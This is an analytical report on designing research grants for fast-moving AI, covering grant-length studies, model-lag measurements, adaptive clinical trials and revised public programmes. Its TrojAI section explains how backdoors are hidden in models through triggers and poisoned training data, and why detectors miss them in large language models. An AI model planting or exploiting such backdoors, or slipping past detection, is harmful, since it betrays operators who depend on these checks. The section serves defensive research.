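What scientists do can also differ from a grant's written terms. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought that one of them, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail, and urged him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. The NIH grant did let him change direction in practice, but by his own account he would have lost his funding if he had not had the data before the renewal date.

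### Length on its own

The best evidence on length alone comes from a survey. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American research institutions to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant. The survey randomly varied the grant's size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and its length, between two and ten years. The professors could spend the money on any research they liked, as with HHMI's funding, so the grants differed only in size and length. Each professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes that the grant would allow.

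Myers and Tham estimate that extending a grant from three years to five would lower the share of professors who chose to work faster by about three percentage points, from an average of 36%. Grant length had no clear effect on the share who would take more risks, except among tenured professors, for whom the same extension would raise that share by about five points more than for untenured professors. Tenured professors already have secure jobs, and a longer grant seems to add to that security rather than replace it.

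Grant length also made no clear difference to how professors would divide the money between salaries, equipment and travel. This counts slightly against the argument that programmes need long funding to hire. But a five-year post may attract a better candidate than a two-year post at the same salary, and a question about budget shares wouldn't measure that. Myers and Tham also cite earlier research in which interruptions to funding made it harder for laboratories to keep skilled staff. Laboratories may need continuous funding, whatever the length of each grant.

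In another part of the survey, an imaginary donor offered each professor a choice between a grant of two to five years and one of six to ten. The professors saw the size of the shorter grant and stated the size at which the longer one would be equally attractive. Myers and Tham fitted the answers to a simple formula, in which A is the amount and D the number of years:

value of a grant = constant × A^0.77 × D^0.23

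At the survey's average grant of about $780,000, this means a professor would give up about $57,000, or 7%, for one more year. Excluding the 10% of respondents most willing to trade money for time lowers the amount to about $34,000. The formula also implies that a professor would accept 14% less money for five years instead of three. Myers and Tham concluded that researchers do not see the length of any single grant as an important constraint, given the other funding they expect.

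In their answers, professors valued money more, relative to time, if their research was expensive, they could easily raise funds elsewhere, or they were comfortable with risk. A funder who offers more years and less money in the hope of bolder research may therefore attract more cautious applicants and put off AI teams that need a lot of computing power.

Only 3.3% of the professors whom Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey, although those who did had similar grant and publication records to those who didn't. A more serious problem is that the answers were hypothetical. A professor who doesn't expect a longer grant to change their research might still work differently after three secure years, and HHMI's scientists took about that long to start outperforming their peers. Still, grant length changed the answers so little that it would be surprising if length alone had doubled the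 number of HHMI's most cited papers.

### Forgiveness for early failure

HHMI's lenient first review is close to what one economic theory recommends. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) describes a worker with two rounds of work, each ending in success or failure. In each round, the worker can shirk, use a familiar method that succeeds with probability p, or try a new one. The new method's estimated probability of success, q, is initially lower than p, but if the method works once, the estimate rises to r, which is higher than p.

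A sensible explorer tries the new method, keeps it if it works, and otherwise goes back to the familiar one. Leaving aside any difference in effort, this beats using the familiar method twice when:

q ≥ p / (1 + r − p)

Suppose that the familiar method works half the time and that one success would raise the estimate for the new method to 70%. The new method is then worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 42%. The worker accepts worse odds in the first round to learn something useful for the second.

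A worker can accept a lower chance of success from a new method if they can use the discovery in more later rounds. With four later rounds instead of one, a new method with a 28% chance of working would be worth trying. If other people's progress made the new method useless after the first round, it would have to be as good as the familiar one from the start. Fast outside progress therefore weakens the case for exploring a method, unless the team learns something it can apply to the next one too.

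Manso then asked how an employer should pay someone to explore. A worker who earns a bonus for every success will stick to the familiar method. The best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for late success, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The employer has to commit to both rounds at the start, because a series of short contracts always costs more, and in some cases no such series would get the worker to explore. The worker also needs prompt feedback to know when to give up on the new method.

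This supports long commitment, but hardly supports fixed deliverables. The explorer's plan includes going back to the old method if the new one fails, and a grant agreement that required the team to keep using the new method would rule that out.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on 379 volunteers at Harvard Business School's laboratory. Each volunteer ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, its price, and the drink's colour, sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and said the manager had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so a volunteer who moved there without changing anything else would do badly at first.

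The volunteers differed only in how the experimenters paid them, in a laboratory currency called francs.

| Contract | Pay | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a round | 60% | 60% |
| Pay for performance | Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration | Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
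| Exploration with threat of termination | As above, but the game ends after round 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| Exploration with threat and pay-off | As above, with 250 francs if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract also produced the highest average profits, at 111 francs a round, compared with 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for pay for performance. Everyone in the first three groups had 20 rounds and complete freedom over how to run the stand, so neither length nor freedom can explain the difference. Profits were higher because the exploration contract didn't reduce pay for early failure but still rewarded later success.

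Both parts of the exploration contract mattered. Volunteers on a fixed wage also lost no pay if they failed, but they spent less time on each decision than those on the exploration contract, and only 55% kept careful notes, compared with 82%. HHMI's funding has the same two parts. It dropped 15.5% of its investigators after their first term and 28% of the rest after their second, and Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's output affected renewal only at the second review. A funder who copied the lenient first review without the stricter second one would be offering something closer to the fixed wage.

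### The threat of an early end

Warning volunteers that the game might stop halfway removed nearly all of the exploration contract's advantage. Most of their early choices were now in the business district, and several explained afterwards that the threat had left them no room to explore. A severance payment worth five rounds of the fixed wage restored a good part of the lost advantage.

The percentages in the last column of the table exclude volunteers whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso looked at where everyone stood after ten rounds, the threat of early termination still did harm, but the benefit of the pay-off was no longer statistically clear. The cut-off of 800 francs also matters, because volunteers could reach it by following the old manager's advice, which made playing safe a reliable way to survive. Playing safe would not work if the milestone were one that no conventional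 method can reach.

In Manso's theory, the threat of termination discourages both shirking and exploration. The better policy depends on whether researchers are more tempted to shirk or to stay with a familiar method. If the new method is much harder work than the familiar one, the funder may do best to promise continued funding even in cases where stopping would later look sensible.

That promise conflicts with the right to stop, which was worth £4 million in the earlier example of a phased programme. A funder can partly reconcile the two by distinguishing between reasons for stopping. If it ends a project because a general AI model can now do the job, it isn't punishing the team for poor early results, and a safer method wouldn't have saved the project. Teams might respond by choosing problems that outsiders are unlikely to solve soon, which is probably what the funder wants. But if the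 funder stops projects because the first milestone went badly, teams have a reason to choose modest milestones, which they know are easier to meet. In both cases, continued support after the decision, like HHMI's two years, makes the threat of stopping less damaging.

Playing a lemonade game for an hour, for an average of $24, is very different from doing science with a career at stake. The result also may not hold in another laboratory. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed it as under way, with an end date in April.

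### Founders who learned to test their ideas

In the lemonade game, the experimenters decided when to stop, but founders of new companies usually make that decision themselves and often carry on too long. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials, with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London, that tested whether training could change this.

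Every firm attended the same number of free training sessions and learned the same techniques, such as customer interviews and surveys. The control group could use them however it liked. The treatment group also learned to write down a theory of why its business should work, derive hypotheses that could turn out false, test them, and revise its plans. One founder who sold electronics had a theory that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He tested it by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

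Research assistants telephoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months. They counted a radical pivot whenever a firm made a major change to what it offered or to whom. Over that period, 34% of all firms abandoned their project, 59% never made a radical pivot, and 6% made more than two. The training raised the chance of abandoning a project by 9.8 percentage points. It also made firms more likely to pivot once or twice, and less likely to pivot not at all or more than twice. Revenue grew faster on average in the trained group, although many firms had no revenue.

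The result on abandonment is firmer than the one on pivots. The original Milan trial, with 116 founders, found more pivots among trained founders. A working-paper version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer pivots, and the published version reports the more complicated pattern. The description of this finding has changed too much between versions for a funder to base a rule about the right number of pivots on it.

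Camuffo and colleagues regard abandonment as a good outcome because it frees founders to work on something better. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how the abandoned projects would have turned out, and training founders to doubt their ideas could lead them to abandon good ones as well as bad ones. The trials also didn't vary anyone's funding. They show that people with the same freedom to change course use it differently if they decide beforehand what would prove them wrong.

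For a research programme, one such hypothesis could be that no general AI model will be able to do a certain task before a certain date. ARIA took a step in this direction when it asked applicants to predict how much off-the-shelf AI would improve. A team can check such a forecast whenever a new model comes out, and if the forecast proves wrong, the team has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the results of its own first experiments.

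Public funders can also give the decision to a manager. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for early-stage energy technology, managers can change a project's milestones, budget or end date while it is running. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney have studied how they use that power. Records of such decisions are harder to interpret than a randomised trial, because managers step in based on how a project is going. A project they cut short or extended might have had the same outcome anyway.

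### How far the results carry over to AI research

Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) note in their overview, *Designing Scientific Grants*, that economists have studied grants less than other ways of funding research. None of the studies above set out to examine a field in which outsiders might overtake a project within months.

The delay in HHMI's results is the biggest obstacle to applying them to AI. HHMI's investigators began to pull ahead after about four years, and at the illustrative rate of 0.3 disruptions a year, only 30% of programmes would get that far without one. The investigators could change direction in the meantime, and the study counted their successes in whatever they ended up doing. A team with five years of funding and a fixed list of deliverables would have to wait just as long, without the freedom to change direction.

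The delay might be shorter in AI. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former HHMI investigators about it, some described moving to a new disease or laboratory animal, which takes a long time. A software team can often switch methods in weeks. But some of the investigators had waited for their first renewal before they branched out, and faster tools would not shorten that wait.

Job security is another difference. HHMI appoints only scientists who have tenure or are on track for it, and the survey found that longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among tenured respondents. Much of the work in an AI programme falls to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers on temporary contracts. Longer grants alone probably won't lead them to take more risks, particularly if they need a publication or finished product to get their next job.

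The lemonade game does not include the kind of change that makes AI research hard to plan. The school is the best location in all 20 rounds, so volunteers could search first and settle later, as those on the exploration contract did. If the best location had moved in round 15, they would have had to search again in the second half, when failure cost them money. A funder who wants teams to keep exploring as AI changes may need to allow a new period of failure without penalty after each major change, and not only at the beginning.

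Start-ups are closer to AI research in pace, and the founders in the trials made their decisions within months. But a founder can abandon a product within days, while a consortium of six universities may need consent from every partner and the funder to change its plans. Another new model may come out before it gets that consent.

The studies support freedom to change methods and tolerance of early failure more strongly than they support longer grants. But the evidence for freedom comes mostly from a comparison in which the researchers with more freedom also had more time and money. A funder with several dozen similar AI projects could get better evidence by giving every team the same budget for the same three years and letting a randomly chosen half rewrite their deliverables without asking permission.

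## Measurements of how far published studies trail current AI models

Published papers already provide evidence that costs less to gather than an experiment on funding terms. Researchers who test an AI model usually name it, and its release date is public, so anyone with enough papers can work out how old the models were when the results were published. Four studies in 2026 did this or something close to it. All four suggest that models go out of date faster than researchers switch to newer ones. It is much less clear from these studies whether the cause is slow research or researchers choosing old models, and the two call for different remedies.

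### Age and distance

The simplest measure is model age, the time between the release of a model and the publication of a study that tests it. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, calculated it for 1,845 publications from 2023 to late November 2026, nearly nine in ten of them journal articles. If a paper covered several models, Gabashvili used the newest, which gives the lowest model age for that paper. Gabashvili also checked whether the developer had released a successor (a later model in the same line) before the paper came out.

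Comparing models by age misses differences in capability between models released at the same time, such as Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore measured the gap in capability. They used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model it covered from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers and identified 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks. They could calculate the gap for 12,668 of these.

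Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, looked only at medicine. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and calculated a lag for the 5,775 whose title or abstract named a model they could date. They measured each lag from the newest release in the model's family that was available when the paper came out. A study that used an early GPT-4 is therefore treated as if it had used the latest one, which can make its lag look shorter than it was.

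The fourth study is about AI models used as research tools, for instance to classify documents or extract data. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined 108,514 papers that cited any of 62 models and found that 22,504 of these papers had used the model they cited. Trišović fitted a curve to each model's yearly use to estimate the time to peak use and the lifespan, which is how long use stays above half of the peak.

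| Study | Papers behind the result | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | 1,845, mostly comparing models | Days from release to publication | Median of 474 |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 in several fields | Index points behind the best public model | Median of 10.45, growing by 4.07 a year |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 in medicine | Quarters since the family's newest release | Mean rose from 1.33 to 6.08 |
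| Trišović | 22,504 that used a model as a tool | Time to peak use, and time above half of the peak | 27% and 23% shorter for each later release year |

### How large the gap is, and whether it is growing

In Gabashvili's sample, the median model age was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because few of the models tested that year had existed for long. Although the median fell slightly in 2026, the 90th percentile rose from 996 days to 1,295, so the fall doesn't mean that research is catching up. The share of papers published after the release of a successor model also rose, from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. Because new models come out every few months, almost any study would be published after a successor's release, however quickly the team worked.

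Gabashvili drew nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers from existing systematic reviews and found nearly all the 2026 papers through new searches, so some of the trend may come from the change in method. The estimate of the overall lag still looks sound, because Kim, Landman and Sundaram had found a median lag of 14.2 months in 5,343 medical papers, and the health-related part of Gabashvili's sample has the same median.

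The capability gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In 17% of the papers, the gap was zero because researchers had tested the best model then available. Over the period, the best models' scores rose by about 12.5 points a year and the gap grew by about 4 points a year, so the models in published studies improved roughly two thirds as fast as the best ones.

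The size of this gap depends heavily on an assumption about when the models were tested, because only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model, the median was 3.52.

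That is a third of the headline figure, for at least two possible reasons. The first is that the samples differ: researchers who record their test dates may also choose models more carefully, and the papers with readable full text came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. The second is that the usual delay between testing and publication may be closer to a year than to six months, in which case much of the 10.45 points is progress made after testing ended. The figures 3.52 and 3.83 are close, which fits the second reason but does not prove it. The gap stayed positive and kept growing under every assumed delay, so the evidence that it exists and is growing is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

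In medicine, the mean lag rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Bin Tareaf and colleagues realised that comparing this rise with zero growth would be misleading. Suppose that 70% of papers study a model family that its developer has stopped updating, and 30% study one that is updated so often that its lag never changes. Each quarter, the first family's lag grows by one quarter, so the mean lag rises by 0.7 quarters even though researchers haven't changed what they do.

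They therefore kept the mix of model families as it was in 2023 and let only the lag within each family change. On that basis, the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329 per quarter, so:

share of the ageing offset = 1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%

An offset of zero would mean that researchers never changed which models they studied, and 100% would mean that they moved to newer ones fast enough to hold the lag constant. Medical researchers were a little over halfway between the two, which is less gloomy than the rise from 1.33 to 6.08 looks by itself.

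AI models used in research are also going out of use faster. Models released in 2019 reached their peak use after 4.0 years on average, and those released in 2022 after 2.0. If lifespans keep shrinking by 23% a year, a model released three years after another will last less than half as long. A model's release year predicted its lifespan far better than its size or design did, so a team can't avoid the problem by choosing a model of a particular size or design.

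Trišović's data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could appear in the results only if it peaked early, but excluding models without a long enough record weakened the trend only modestly. Annual counts also can't precisely time a peak that comes after eighteen months. Even so, a team that spends three years building software around one model should expect most other researchers to have moved on to other models before it finishes.

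### Slow research or old choices

Peer review accounts for less than half of the delay. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could compare the dates of receipt and publication. The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal then took a median of 137 days to publish it. Of the articles published after a successor model's release, 80.6% had also reached the journal after that release. Gabashvili also compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models to the quarter with the newest and found that 84% of the difference in model age existed before submission.

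The dates don't show what happened in those ten months. A team might have worked throughout, starting on the day of the model's release. It might also have picked a nine-month-old model and finished in four weeks, or lost half a year to a rejection by another journal. Gabashvili found no clear sign that models were older at submission in studies with human judges or complicated procedures, although one might expect them to be. This evidence is weak because the records didn't show who or what had done the judging in 60% of cases.

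Gringras and Salahshoor also don't establish why studies lag, but one of their results suggests that researchers' choices are part of the reason. In 4,014 papers, about a third of their sample, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. Slow research can't easily explain this. But 2,588 of these cases involve GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of GPT-4, and they counted an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of those researchers may have used something better. Others may have had little choice because they couldn't afford GPT-4.

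Only Bin Tareaf and colleagues take a firm position on what causes the lag. They found that randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance and give the strongest medical evidence, involved models a median of 4.6 quarters older than those in other studies. They attribute this gap to "what rigorous work chooses to evaluate" rather than to the years that trials take. Their evidence is that 62% of the trials concerned a discontinued model family, meaning one with no release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials lagged by only 0.02 quarters more than other designs.

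This doesn't follow from their data. Only 22 trials named a current family, as they acknowledge, but the bigger problem is how they measured lag. Suppose two trials start in spring 2023 and publish two years later, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. The first counts as a study of a discontinued family. The second is dated by the newest GPT-4 version available at publication, as if the team had switched to it, which removes most of the two years from its lag. A long trial that began on a popular model can therefore look as if its team chose the wrong model, while a long trial on a family that stayed in development can look quick. This way of measuring lag nearly guarantees the finding that all designs are equally current within updated families.

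The difference of 4.6 quarters is uncertain. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared means instead of medians, it shrank to 1.6 quarters and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

Both causes probably matter, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Gabashvili suggests that researchers report the date of their last test, which would take one line and make the question much easier to answer. When planning a programme, starting with an old model is the easier problem to avoid, since a team with enough money and access can choose a better one on the first day. In a three-year trial, even a good initial choice will be superseded before the trial ends.

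### What a count of papers leaves out

A finding can still be true even if the model tested is old. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in capability between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions about AI and those in papers with positive ones. Nobody reran the studies on newer models, though, so the negative results may not hold for them. That probably depends on the question. A model's score on a licensing exam is a poor guide to its successor's, but a finding about how doctors react to confident wrong advice may last much longer, because it is partly about doctors. Researchers are more likely to mislead readers when they generalise beyond the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI as a whole.

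The four studies also measured individual papers rather than programmes, and none compared research by the length or terms of its funding. A five-year programme could look up to date throughout by publishing ten papers, each on a new model, while a six-month project could test a model that was already three years old. A team that drops a line of work because a new model has made it pointless may publish nothing, and so be missing from these samples. A count of papers would also miss a change of direction within a programme, such as TrojAI's late move to language models. These measurements therefore describe one hazard, that newer systems replace the ones under study, but not how often programmes are overtaken.

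### The model as a replaceable part

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that a trial team could commit to the newest model available when it registers its plan and adapt from there, or it could treat the model as a replaceable component of the trial instead of its subject. Under the second approach, a trial would test whether a certain kind of assistant, kept up to date by the hospital under stated rules, reduces medical errors, rather than whether a particular model does. This suggestion is good even if their diagnosis is wrong, and it is more useful if trials really are slow.

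Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) had already worked out much of the idea in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*. Usually, developers freeze a model before deployment, and researchers test that frozen version. Rosenthal and colleagues would test the whole system: the model, its users, the interface, and the procedure for making changes. The changes they would permit include replacing the underlying language model, even with one from another company.

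Medicine has precedents for changing a study while it runs. For more than thirty years, some early-stage trials have used incoming results to adjust which treatment the next patients receive. In platform trials, researchers can also add and drop treatments under a single master plan, following rules they set in advance. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, notes that researchers could add new versions of a model to such a trial as new treatments and retire old ones. Platform trials also save money. In *Adaptive platform trials*, Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026) give the example of an intensive-care doctor with several questions about the same patients. Running a separate trial for each question would duplicate infrastructure, and the trials would compete for participants. The US Food and Drug Administration has a related procedure, the predetermined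 change control plan, which sets limits in advance on how a machine-learning medical device may change.

*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance on AI medical devices, warns that an unvalidated update could harm patients. Rosenthal and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics and in systems that work without human supervision. Hospitals would also have to pay for continuous monitoring, and patient outcomes, the most important thing to monitor, are among the hardest to collect.

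Current record-keeping also isn't good enough for trials that swap models partway through. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of 73 medical trials. Only 23% fully reported the model version, including whether it had changed during the trial and why. Only 27% gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. With records like these, nobody could tell which patients had received help from which model.

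### A three-year trial planned both ways

Suppose a group of hospitals has 36 months and funding for 1,200 patients to test whether an AI assistant helps junior doctors avoid wrong diagnoses. Approvals and training take the first nine months, recruitment takes the next eighteen, and follow-up, analysis and publication take the last nine. The team randomly assigns half of the patients to doctors who use the assistant and half to doctors who don't. The doctors without the assistant misdiagnose 20% of their patients. Suppose also that the assistant would cut this rate by 4 percentage points with the model available at the start, by 6 with a later model and by 8 with a third.

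With a fixed model, the team picks the newest one in month 0, when it is two months old, and uses it for all 600 patients in the assisted group. If the company withdraws the model in month 20, the team may be unable to finish the trial as planned. A team can avoid this by choosing a model with open weights, which it can run on its own computers for as long as it likes.

With a replaceable model, the team specifies the assistant's job, the information it may receive, what it may show the doctor, and the test any model must pass. The test might consist of 300 old cases with known diagnoses, followed by two weeks of running in the background with the output hidden from doctors. Recruitment begins with the original model, nine months after the team chose it. In months 15 and 21, the team tests the newest model, again two months old, and installs it if it passes and does at least as well as the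 current one. Each model is used for 200 patients over six months. The team compares them with the 200 unassisted patients from the same six months, in case the hospitals are improving for other reasons.

| | Fixed model | Replaceable model |
|---|---|---|
| When the team chooses | Month 0 | Months 0, 15 and 21 |
| Assisted patients per model | 600 | 200 |
| Overall reduction in wrong diagnoses | 4 points, give or take 4.3 | 6 points, give or take 4.2 |
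| Reduction for each model separately | As above | 4, 6 and 8 points, each give or take 7 or 8 |
| Age of the newest model at publication | 38 months | 17 months |

The margins are 95% ranges, and the estimates are what each trial would find on average. The fixed trial would quite likely fail to rule out that the assistant has no effect. The replaceable trial probably would rule it out, but only because the example assumes that later models are better. It would also give a much less precise estimate for any single model. The team couldn't show that the third model was better than the first, because the difference would be 4 points, give or take about 10. Any improvement might also come partly from doctors getting used to the assistant. To separate this from the effect of a better model, the team could run the old and new models side by side for a while, but that takes more patients.

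A good part of the gain in recency doesn't require switching models. If the approvals described the assistant without naming a model, a team with a fixed design could wait until month 9 to choose one. The model would then be 29 months old at publication instead of 38, with no loss of precision. The waiting calculation led to the same advice for programmes with long experiments.

Even the trial with replaceable models would report on a model about as old as the median model in Gabashvili's papers from 2026. Its advantage is that when the results come out, the hospitals could run the latest model through the same 300-case test within days and see whether it would have qualified. Qualifying wouldn't prove that the new model helps patients, but the hospitals would have some basis for a guess, because the trial would have recorded test scores and patient outcomes for three models instead of the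 one in a fixed trial.

A fixed model is still the right choice when a regulator has to approve one particular product, or when researchers want to understand the model itself. A team mapping the internal workings of a certain network can't swap it halfway through without starting again. Replacement is also impractical if an ethics committee needs six months to approve each change, since every model would then be eight months old before the first patient benefited from it. The grant agreement also has to allow replacements. Both trials in the example last three years and recruit the same number of patients, but if the deliverable names a model, the team needs the funder's permission to replace it in month 15 and again in month 21.

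## Three public programmes that were revised while running

Replacing a model, method or deliverable halfway through a programme requires a manager with the power to allow it. Managers of three public programmes have used that power and explained what they did. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, looked for hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. ARIA called off the £18 million machine-learning competition in its Safeguarded AI programme, and its Scaling Compute programme funds new kinds of AI hardware. Outside progress overtook part of each programme, and all three continued with revised plans.

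### TrojAI and the arrival of large language models

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. For instance, an attacker could poison the training data of an AI system that guards a computer network so that it ignores any traffic carrying the trigger.

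IARPA presented the programme to potential research teams in February 2019, published its formal call in May and started work in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, that the original goal was to tell whether a finished model contained a trojan. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme for a second phase, which added more kinds of AI and the task of removing trojans.

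TrojAI ran as a series of challenge rounds. For each round, testers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, trained a collection of models, some clean and some with trojans. They gave the research teams part of the collection to practise on and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, the testers ran these on the secret models, and a public leaderboard showed the results. Then another round began, often with a different kind of model or trigger. The nineteenth round is dated April 2024, so a new round began about every three months on average.

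This format let IARPA change the kind of model studied without redesigning the programme. Early rounds used image classifiers, later ones used models that judge the sentiment of a text, answer questions or learn by trial and error, and large language models came last. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the same month as IARPA's first presentation and released ChatGPT in November 2022, but a team can't inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if the developer keeps them private. Reese and colleagues credit Meta's release of its LLaMA models in February 2023 with letting TrojAI start on large language models. The April 2024 round, fourteen months later, used such models.

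By then the teams had settled on two ways of finding trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and takes little computing power, and it worked best on small models when a team had similar clean and trojaned ones to compare. As models grew, the trace of a trojan became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computing power but scaled better to larger models, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

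The leaderboard results were more encouraging. One of the main scores was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In the April 2024 round, four teams scored 1. But every trojan in that round worked more than 95% of the time when its trigger appeared. When the testers tried the same four detectors on 12 language models with less reliable trojans, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was about what guessing would get. A similar test on question-answering models from August 2023 had lowered scores by a median of less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but a manager who looked only at the leaderboard in 2024 could have concluded that the teams had nearly solved the problem for language models.

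Detectors often adapted too closely to the models of one round. Many still worked on a new model design, but not after a change in training time or learning rate. A method that worked on images often failed on text, so each change of domain took the teams a lot of work. Frequent rounds kept TrojAI closer to current AI than a single five-year specification would have, but they also rewarded teams for tuning their detectors to the next test. Teams got better at reusing earlier rounds to make their detectors more general, although Reese and colleagues still count this as an open problem. Combining detectors from several teams also worked better than combining several from one team, which is an argument for funding more than one approach at once.

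Repair got less attention than detection. IARPA had added it to the plan in 2022, but the programme turned to it only towards the end. Teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before the model saw them, and correcting the model itself by retraining it or removing parts of it. Two correction methods scored well on a measure that combined disabling trojans with preserving the model's normal accuracy. Neither could guarantee that a trojan was gone, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved.

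TrojAI never covered speech and audio models, models with more than about seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. The last three are roughly the systems an organisation would most want to check in 2026. The programme also began with trojans that caused simple misclassifications, such as mistaking one object for another, and did not originally anticipate trojans that switch off a language model's safeguards or make it write insecure code.

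Reese and colleagues write that the programme feels as if it is "ending too soon", although they expect other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to take up the work. Programme managers tend to want more time, and extra years might not have been enough anyway. The testers found it harder to produce good collections of clean and trojaned models as the models got larger, so a longer programme would probably have needed much more computing power too.

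One of its more useful findings, made by accident, was that clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like trojans, such as always associating cows with grass. At first these "natural trojans" were a nuisance because they set off false alarms. But an attacker could exploit them too, and some methods for finding planted trojans can also help find and fix natural ones. The testers later looked for natural trojans in language models as well, which they would have had no reason to do under a grant that paid only for detecting planted trojans in image classifiers.

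### Two reasons for the Safeguarded AI pivot

The thesis ARIA published for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024 had two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could help run systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. The second was to use that demonstration to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what an AI proposes against a formal description of what is safe.

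The machine-learning strand would have supplied the AI inside the gatekeeper. In its April 2025 call for the strand's first phase, ARIA said the winning team would take copies of a frontier model and train them further to write mathematical models of the world, reason from them consistently, check whether a plan is safe, and train controllers that meet the safety requirements. ARIA had been preparing the strand since at least August 2024, when it asked possible teams to express an interest (ARIA, 2024).

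ARIA dropped the competition after a short conversation. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, David Dalrymple, then the programme director, recalled telling two colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was an option but quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Dalrymple said the decision came close to the 1 October application deadline, so ARIA probably stopped the competition several weeks before it explained why.

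Dalrymple's reason was that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple stressed that this was a response to a trend across four or five models, not to one release.

In a rewritten thesis published in May 2026, ARIA gave a second reason, which was that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The plan had also relied on the hope that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this hope had proved wrong.

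ARIA has sometimes presented both changes as results of faster AI progress, but they undermined different parts of the plan. Faster progress made the machine-learning team unnecessary but left the rest intact, since ARIA could have kept the gatekeeper and the power grids and used general-purpose models for the four jobs. After hope for consensus faded, a dedicated team could still have done useful work, but even a perfect demonstration would probably not have led to the agreement ARIA wanted.

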